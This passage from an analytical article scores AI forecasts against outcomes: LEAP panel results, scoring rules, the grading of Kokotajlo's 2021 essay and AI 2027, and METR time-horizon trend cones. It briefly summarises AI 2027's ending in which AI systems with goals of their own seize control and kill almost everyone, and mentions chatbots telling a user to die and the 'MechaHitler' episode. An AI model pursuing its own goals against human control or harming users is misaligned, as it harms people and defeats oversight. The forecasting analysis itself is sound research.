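Cotra came third overall, despite her revenue forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff members Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th of 413 ranked forecasters, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st. All three had agreed to be named, so they may not be typical of the organisation's staff.

Rankings also depended on when people answered. Kokotajlo was 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who forecast before the o3 announcement. Of the 40 people ranked above him, 33 (83%) answered after the announcement, compared with 67% of everyone ranked. Knowing about o3 probably helped them, so a fair ranking has to compare people who answered at about the same time.

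People who expected very advanced AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One year of benchmark scores therefore couldn't show which group was right about the longer run. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence of when machines will outperform human workers.

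### How LEAP collects its forecasts

LEAP began in June 2025. Besides the fixed payments, its organisers offer prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, superforecasters 90 and members of the public 29. The number of experts taking part fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third.

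To separate individuals' uncertainty from disagreement between them, the researchers fit a distribution to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, pool the distributions and divide the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance of individual forecasts + variance of their means

Across all questions that asked for percentiles, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. The spread of their medians therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

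The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7% to 35%. The pooled distribution widens with lead time, as a probability cone should, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling forecasts in this way can produce a badly calibrated distribution even if every individual is well calibrated.

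The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to LEAP's scenario question on slow, moderate or rapid progress.

### LEAP's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy report on the XPT but doesn't appear to have published one on LEAP yet. The results below come from its summaries of individual rounds and from Todd, a panel member.

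| Question | Median forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 1 January 2028 | Experts: 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most respondents: about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

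The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath, where the score reached 94% more than fifteen months before the date in the question. That is far above 70%, the top of both the median expert's range and the middle half of experts' medians. Even for the end of 2030, only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more.

If the final result is 94%, a forecaster who answered 38%, 55% and 70% gets a weighted interval score of (19.5 + 32) ÷ 1.5, or about 34. The median alone would score 39. Stating a range reduces the penalty by only about 12%, because the whole range was too low.

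The forecast for AI-assisted work was much closer, with an error of 1.7 points, less than a third of the pooled distribution's standard deviation. This question also had a starting figure that later changed. The panel's background notes put the share of AI-assisted work hours at 2% in November 2024, but a newer version of the same research gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% result uses the revised method, the share rose by about 40%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% would then have underestimated the share but overestimated its growth, because they expected it to double.

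According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

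LEAP's experts also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed about a year later. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the forecasters' reasons. Many of the more confident forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Many of the doubters pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication. They were partly forecasting how long recognition would take, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean they thought the mathematics was beyond AI.

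As with the AI Impacts milestones, these early results probably make the panel look more pessimistic than the final results will. For questions about the highest value reached by a certain date, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong years early, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the date arrives.

### Two results for LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of that year.

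The 53% figure doesn't conflict with the institute's 33%, which is only a minimum. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the test has 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Eight correct answers would give 53%. The two figures could therefore come from different models on the same problems, or from different quarterly sets of similar size.

Each problem on the test is worth almost 7 points, so the experts' median of 14% for 2026 meant about two correct answers. When the round took place, the four leading models had solved one problem each. The same reader points out that they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. This makes the improvement seem smaller than a rise from 7% to 33%, although the question asks for the best single model. Either result is well above the experts' forecast for 2026, and 33%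 equals their median for the end of 2030.

### Todd's own forecasts

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and made forecasts he calls formal but rushed. He later checked five and counted three as inside his intervals and two as misses.

| Question | Todd's median | His assessment in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | Much too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | Much too low |
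| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track for his range of about 5 to 9 hours |
| Work assisted by AI | 12% by 2027 | The end-2025 result was inside his interval |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225bn by the end of 2026 | Perhaps too high, but inside his interval |

Two of the three successes were provisional because the time horizon and revenue forecasts were for the end of December. The time horizon range was still useful. It excluded the 3 hours that most of the panel expected, so Todd had taken a clear position that could have been wrong.

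Three out of five is a reasonable result if these were the 50% ranges that LEAP usually collects, since about half should contain the outcome. If Todd meant them as 80% intervals, he should have expected four to contain it, but a calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two of five unrelated 80% intervals about a quarter of the time. The direction of the misses is more informative, though both were on benchmarks that rose with the same improvement in models.

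The date given for Todd's FrontierMath forecast may be wrong. Murphy and colleagues describe forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, but none for 2026. Todd also says that he was more optimistic than most, which fits a forecast of 32% for the end of 2025 better than one for the end of 2026. If the forecast was for the end of 2025, it was about 8 points below the result of roughly 40%, which is an ordinary error for a forecast made a few months ahead. He forecast 97% for the end of 2030, and the score was already 94% in September 2026.

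Todd gives two reasons for his early underestimates. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. He also didn't appreciate that a rise in score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds a fixed number of percentage points each year will be too low in the middle of the scale, where scores rise fastest. A wider range around such a forecast would have covered more outcomes, but its centre would still have been too low.

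He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. A score based only on benchmarks and revenue would leave out these more cautious forecasts.

### Comparing the survey with LEAP

The survey's medians look better than LEAP's, especially on FrontierMath, but the two projects had different respondents and lead times. The survey's respondents were mostly followers of its organisers and expected very fast progress. LEAP's organisers invited prominent specialists, most of whom expected slower progress. The survey's respondents forecast about a year ahead, while LEAP's main FrontierMath question had a lead time of almost two and a half years, so LEAP's respondents had to predict the rapid gains of 2026 as well as those of 2025.

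The two FrontierMath questions also had different starting figures. Late respondents to the survey saw OpenAI's 24% for o3, while LEAP's respondents saw 19% several months later. If Todd's 32% was for the end of 2025, most of the panel expected a lower score with only a few months to go. The survey's median for the same date was 40%, even though its respondents had answered at least six months earlier. That would suggest that these forecasts depended more on who answered and which starting figure they saw than on lead time.

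Revenue is the other subject that the survey and the panel both covered, and both groups' forecasts were too low. The survey's median was about half the actual figure after one year. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for the end of 2026, and revenue had already reached $100 billion by July. Their error was smaller at that point, but it could still grow over the remaining five months.

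## Scenarios of AI progress checked against events

In the AI Digest survey and LEAP, forecasters mostly predict a number for a set date. A written scenario can contain dozens of claims, some as vague as "the hype is building", so a grader first has to decide which sentences are predictions and what would make them true. Graders have done this for two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* and a 2021 essay about the years to 2026.

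### The 2021 essay, claim by claim

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
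|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as the lead time grew from about one year to about three.

A count like this rewards easy claims, so the grader also rated difficulty, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for a claim not supported by any trend. Each claim earned 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness, multiplied by its difficulty, and the average score was 3.37. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 when the research group Arb graded his predictions on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the evaluation calls the comparison somewhat unfair.

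This scoring method also favours bold claims. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right earns 3 points on average (0.3 × 2 × 5), while a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right earns 2. All the claims graded as wrong in Kokotajlo's essay had a difficulty of at least 3, so the method favoured the essay.

The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. The measured error in one forecast depended heavily on which model was used for comparison. The essay put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader first compared this with a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which made the forecast about 14 times too high. A reader then pointed to another model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which reduced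 the error to a factor of 1.7.

The grader also tried to automate the work with the language model o3-mini. The model found two valid claims that the grader had missed but overlooked others, which suggests that two careful readers of the same story may disagree about how many predictions it contains. On a scale from 0 to 2, its correctness scores differed from the human scores by 0.75 on average, partly because the model couldn't search the web.

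### Why the technical claims did better

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He explained that he based his technical forecasts on what language models could already do. Once a model could predict text, the obvious next step was to train it to write text, which gives a chatbot. Developers could then let it write notes to itself before answering, and later have several copies check one another's work. These steps correspond to chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. He got the order right and says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

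Kokotajlo's political forecasts depended on what particular people and companies would decide. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to increase until, by 2026, liberals and conservatives used separate versions of the internet. He was also extrapolating from 2021, when he felt that many technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He expected AI to make this more effective and provoke a backlash. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several other companies became more neutral or moved towards Donald Trump. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but he isn't certain because the people who run covert influence campaigns don't publish their results.

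Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also says that the technical forecasts held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo's explanation is that anyone willing to extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph could forecast capabilities, but no such line exists for how voters or governments will respond. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. Nardo draws on Kokotajlo's interview and the 2025 evaluation, whose remark about technical claims is based on a quick skim. None of the three sources gives separate counts for technical and political claims.

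Some of Kokotajlo's forecasts are exceptions. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought companies would produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. One of his political forecasts was wrong about timing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he foresaw US restrictions on chip exports to China but expected them in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022.

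Readers in 2026 know this essay partly because its predictions turned out well. A fair test of narrative forecasting would grade a group of stories chosen before the outcomes were known.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* uses the same year-by-year method over a shorter period. It begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. By early 2027, AI systems have almost fully automated coding. They then speed up AI research, and by the end of that year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the developers keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the developers slow down and humans stay in charge.

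The AI 2027 scenario includes numerical forecasts as well as a story, so AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could measure how far events had kept up. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year, reports each result for 2025 as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the scenario has a quantity doubling three times in a year and it actually doubles twice, the multiplier is about 0.67.

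| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Its valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, compared with about two in the scenario, so by this simple reckoning it grew at a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Overall, the authors estimated that the quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

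They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents appeared but struggled to attract wide use, and coding agents began to change how programmers work. Some of these predictions were easy. The authors note that a passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

Other passages were hard to resolve. The scenario predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had told a user to die or behaved erratically in other ways. The "MechaHitler" episode followed, but users had partly provoked it, and a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke. The authors therefore left open whether the episode counts against their prediction.

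### How the choice of average changes the result

The 65% figure depends on how 15 separate predictions are combined. Averaging within categories and then across them gives between 58% and 66%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Suppose all seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, had a multiplier of 0.55. The direct average would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15 = 0.76. The average of the five categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5 = 0.64. These figures are invented but close to the published ones.

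The authors prefer the category average because they consider the supply of computing power less central than what AI can do with it, where most of their uncertainty lies. The reason is sensible, but they gave it after the results were in. Someone who wanted to call the scenario 84% on pace could also have defended that choice.

A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objects that any such average hides the most important measure. In *AI 2027*, the events from 2027 onwards follow from AI speeding up AI research. Its own authors estimate that this speed-up, or "uplift", was only 17% of what they had predicted.

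The uplift figure is low partly because the authors had reduced their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which put the starting point below what the scenario assumed. The evidence on uplift is also poor. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The two results are in opposite directions, though they come from different tools and settings.

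### One set of results, two time-horizon curves

Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was either 0.66 or 1.04 times the pace *AI 2027* predicted, depending on the curve used for comparison. The lower figure uses an erroneous graph shared when the scenario was published, and the higher one uses a corrected curve taken from the middle of the model runs that matched the scenario's dates.

The authors treat the corrected curve as the fairer comparison because it shows what their model implied. But readers in 2025 saw the erroneous original, and a forecaster who can replace a published curve afterwards has an advantage. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project post mentions a circulating graph with four curves: a plain exponential, the erroneous original, Kokotajlo's most likely path and Lifland's median. Each would give a different result if graded as the forecast.

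A match in 2025 is also weak evidence about 2026, because the curve bends upwards. The corrected version reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's record in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, about one every six weeks.

### From a pace to a date

The authors use the multiplier to adjust their expectations. The scenario reaches full coding automation in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which gives late 2027. Superintelligence would follow by mid-2029 instead of the end of 2027. The authors then used their newer AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period from coding automation to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

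The choice of average also affects when coding automation is projected to arrive. At 84% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about May 2027, and at 58%, in about April 2028.

This calculation slows the whole scenario by the same factor. It assumes that if progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, it will also run at 65% once AI is supposed to be accelerating its own development. If that acceleration is much weaker than the authors think, no single multiplier will give the right date. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expected coding automation later than the adjusted scenario implied. Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

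In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75%, within a range of roughly 70% to 90% depending on the measures and the averaging. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 forecasts for computing power, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The worst remaining error was on public attention to AI, where the survey the project had chosen showed no increase.

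The story was also clearly wrong about China, which it showed bringing its AI laboratories and computing power together under central control in mid-2026. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

### Why a detailed story is close to a point estimate

A scenario written as a story has to pick one outcome, even where a range would allow several. *AI 2027* gave $18 billion for the leading company's revenue rather than a range such as $12 billion to $25 billion, so a grader can score that number only by its distance from the result. Nardo calls the 2021 essay a point estimate for this reason, although it is mostly qualitative.

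Nardo considers *AI 2027* less precise because it has two endings and its authors published broad distributions for their timelines. That is true of the later years, but the endings diverge only in late 2027, so the story gives a single path for everything graders have checked so far. Lifland told Filan (2026), on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team wrote the second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were, so the two endings don't mark the limits of a range.

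The summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the scenario the team's "best guess". For the scenario's main date, this means something close to the most likely year (the mode). Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2027 when work began in early 2024. It had moved later by publication, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

The mode of a forecast can be much earlier than its median, because the event could happen much later than expected but can't happen in the past. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to an arrival before 2027, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and less to each later year. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. The forecaster gives an 80% chance to arrival after 2027, so a scenario that places the event in that year will probably turn out too early even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

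Another problem, which Lifland also described, is that choosing the most likely event at every step makes a story too uneventful. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors therefore added some surprises, although they knew that each one was unlikely.

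Every added detail makes the whole story less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Some details in *AI 2027* were far less likely than 80%. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems have in the scenario. So one false detail is no reason to reject such a story, and the rest of it gains little support when a single detail proves true.

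### The case for writing stories anyway

Scenario writers know that their stories will be wrong in many places. Their main argument is that a concrete path can be checked early. In the procedure AI Futures Project describes, forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait to see whether events roughly follow it, and adjust the expected speed. A forecast such as "50% by 2035" gives readers nothing to check for years.

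This is a good argument for publishing intermediate forecasts, but they don't have to be written as a story. The 65% figure is based on 15 numbers that could have been published in a table. With a story, readers can also check the direction of events, such as whether companies are concentrating on coding agents, which often can't be expressed as a number.

Stories also take more work to revise than a probability distribution, which a forecaster can update in minutes. Lifland told Filan that the team could easily change the computing figures, but that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. The team made few such changes, even as Kokotajlo's median moved.

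Another argument, which Kokotajlo made to Collier, is that working through a possibility in detail can reveal that it is more plausible than it seemed, or that the plot has holes nobody can fix. For example, when writing the second ending of *AI 2027*, its authors tried to give humanity enough time to make its AI systems safe, but couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. They settled for an ending in which a few months' delay happens to be enough. The attempt taught them something about their own assumptions, but it isn't evidence that events will go that way.

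*AI 2027* can be compared with the AI Digest survey in a limited way. *AI 2027* was about 10% too low on OpenAI's revenue for 2025, while the survey's median for three companies was almost 50% too low. The survey did better on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 7 points too high after a year, while *AI 2027* was more than 10 points too high after a few months. *AI 2027* was written later and may have drawn on newer revenue figures. Both forecasts were also point estimates rather than ranges.

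### LEAP's three scenarios

Forecasters can avoid choosing one path by using a set of scenarios. LEAP's first survey, for example, described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of work done in days to months |
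| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Slow, and only in some modern homes | As fast as most people in any US home | Faster than most people in any home worldwide |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not people use it. Murphy and colleagues count a capability as achieved only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional could in 2025, and for no more than that professional's pay. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress by then.

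A vote produces a definite result from vague descriptions, but voters may interpret those descriptions differently. By 2030, AI may have passed the moderate level in mathematics but still be at the slow level in household robotics, and panellists would have to decide how much each should count. People already disagree about how current AI compares with the slow scenario. One critic thought the scenario described something close to AGI, far beyond anything likely by 2030, but a co-author of the paper replied that some people thought AI had already reached it.

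The result also depends on who votes. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but in the first three rounds each group made up between a fifth and a quarter of the experts. This discrepancy may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups' forecasts.

### Vote shares or probabilities?

The experts predicted each scenario's vote share, but the institute first reported their average answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as probabilities. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the two can be very different.

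Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so her expected vote share is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 10 = 25%. That is her best answer if the organisers score squared error, as LEAP does for point estimates. If they scored absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 10%, which also differs from the 20% chance she gives rapid progress.

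Few respondents probably did this calculation during the survey. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question and given probabilities. Some of the published averages therefore probably mix vote shares with probabilities, and nobody can now separate the two.

The institute's researchers accepted the criticism and corrected the report and the launch post to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". They defended asking about a vote on the grounds that they can score the answers and reward accuracy, which they couldn't do with a question about what is "really" true. They also argued that the correction had little effect on their main findings, because those rested on many other questions.

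A small change in wording would have kept the vote and produced a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute made that change in its 2026 question on AGI, which asked for the chance of a majority vote. A majority either forms or doesn't, so the answer can be graded with a Brier score.

### Scoring ordered scenarios

If the answers are probabilities, the ranked probability score suits scenarios that have a natural order. It works like the CRPS, but with a few categories in place of a continuous scale. For each cut-off k between neighbouring categories, let Fₖ be the forecast probability of an outcome at or below it, and let Oₖ be 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if not. Then:

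RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

LEAP's scenarios have two cut-offs, "slow" and "slow or moderate". On average, the experts gave 28% to slow, 49% to moderate and 23% to rapid, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.28 and 0.77. If the panel chooses "rapid", both outcomes are 0 and the score is 0.28² + 0.77² = 0.67. If it chooses "moderate", the outcomes are 0 and 1 and the score is 0.28² + 0.23² = 0.13.

An ordinary Brier score over the three categories ignores their order. Suppose two forecasters each give "rapid" 20%, the first puts the remaining 80% on "moderate", the second puts it on "slow", and the outcome is "rapid". Both get a Brier score of 1.28. The ranked probability score is 0.64 for the first forecaster, whose 80% was one category away from the outcome, and 1.28 for the second, whose 80% was two away.

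The next table also scores two other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid, which leaves 39% for slow. In a February 2026 LEAP survey, the blogger who writes Bayesian Investor gave 3% to slow, 48% to moderate and 49% to rapid. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast (slow / moderate / rapid) | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
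|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 28 / 49 / 23 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Economists, 39 / 47 / 14 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian Investor, 3 / 48 / 49 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Certain of moderate, 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Equal chances | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

A forecaster who is certain of "moderate" has in effect given a point estimate, which gets a perfect score if the panel agrees and a poor one otherwise. If the LEAP experts' percentages were correct probabilities, that forecast would score 0.51 on average and the experts' own forecast would score 0.38, about a quarter less.

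Treating the same answers as vote shares can reverse the ranking. Suppose the panel splits 10% slow, 50% moderate and 40% rapid. If the grader treats the answers as probabilities, "moderate" counts as the outcome, and the experts beat Bayesian Investor, 0.13 to 0.24 (lower is better). If the grader instead puts the actual vote shares into the formula, the cumulative outcomes are 0.10 and 0.60, and Bayesian Investor beats the experts, 0.01 to 0.06.

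### Scenario sets without probabilities

Many published scenario sets can't be scored even this way. The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science have published AI scenarios without probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, prioritized the scenarios most relevant to policymakers' decisions. These may not be the most likely scenarios, so their range isn't a prediction interval.

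A grader can check individual statements in a scenario if they have a date and a measurable result. LEAP's description of software work comes close, because it gives a job length and a success rate. A statement like "AI becomes widely used" would be too vague unless the scenario defined how many users that meant. A grader can also ask which scenario came closest overall, though the answer depends on how much weight each part of the description gets. Without probabilities for the scenarios, a grader can't check their calibration or calculate a CRPS.

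Scenarios about policy are also hard to grade because readers may act on them. If a government reads a scenario about losing control of AI and tightens its rules, and the disaster doesn't happen, the scenario may have been wrong about the danger, or it may have been right and helped prevent the disaster. To tell these apart, a grader would need to estimate what would have happened under the old rules.

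## Trend extrapolations with probability cones

To build a probability cone, a forecaster extends a trend, checks how far similar extensions missed in the past, and draws wider intervals at the lead times where the misses were larger. The cone's width therefore comes from data, whereas scenario writers choose how far apart to place their paths. The trend line alone is a point estimate, but it can be hard to beat. In the XPT, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the recent trend.

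### From past errors to a cone

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed such a method for the costs of technologies, many of which fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. They use the logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. Building the cone takes four steps:

1. Average the yearly changes over the last m years to estimate the trend.
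2. Extend the trend from the latest value. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average change.
3. Measure how much the yearly changes varied around their average. Call this standard deviation K.
4. Widen the interval as the lead time grows, and check the widths against actual past errors.

For the last step, Farmer and Lafond assume that each year's change is the trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks never fade. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error after τ years is:

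K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m term accounts for error in the slope, which the forecaster estimated from only m years. This error shifts the forecast more the further the line extends. The fraction corrects for estimating K from the same few years. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) as a multiple of K.

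| Lead time | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 |

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the later years in the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

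The errors grew with lead time much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Costs that fell unusually fast in one year tended to do so in the next year too. After Farmer and Lafond added a term for this correlation, the errors closely followed the predicted distribution. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years, but few records were long enough to test this.

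The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond fitted the size of the correlation term to the same errors it had to explain. They also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known. The 6,391 forecasts were also not all independent tests. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), points out that the errors for a single technology are related because the forecasts overlap.

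They also found that technologies that improved faster improved less steadily, with K equal to roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. This matters for AI in particular, because a fast trend needs a wide cone.

### A worked example with the METR time horizon

In late 2025, the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The next table extrapolates from that figure using doubling times of seven months, which is close to the long-run trend, and four months, which is close to the more recent one.

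| Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 15.8 hours | 170 hours |
| 4 months | 38.5 hours | 2,466 hours |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 14.5 |

After one year, the slower trend projects two working days and the faster one a working week. After three years, the slower trend projects about a month of full-time work and the faster one more than a year. A three-month difference in doubling time produces a 14-fold difference in the three-year forecast because the faster trend doubles nine times in that period and the slower one only about five times.

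The range between the two projections has no probability attached, but Farmer and Lafond's results can be used to calculate a rough prediction interval. Suppose we treat 2019 to 2025 as six yearly changes with a seven-month doubling time, and assume that time horizons grow as unevenly as the cost data suggest for such a fast trend. Their formula then gives an 80% interval of about 4 to 69 hours after one year, and about 9 to 3,100 hours after three. Only the rough size of these intervals is meaningful, because a time horizon isn't a cost and has grown faster than any technology in their data improved.

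The starting value is also uncertain because it comes from a fitted curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For Claude Opus 4.5, *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower bound, a larger ratio than the one between the two projections after a year.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole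 trend line without changing its slope.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model's horizon can rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without an unusual gain in ability.

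### Benchmark forecasts for January 2026

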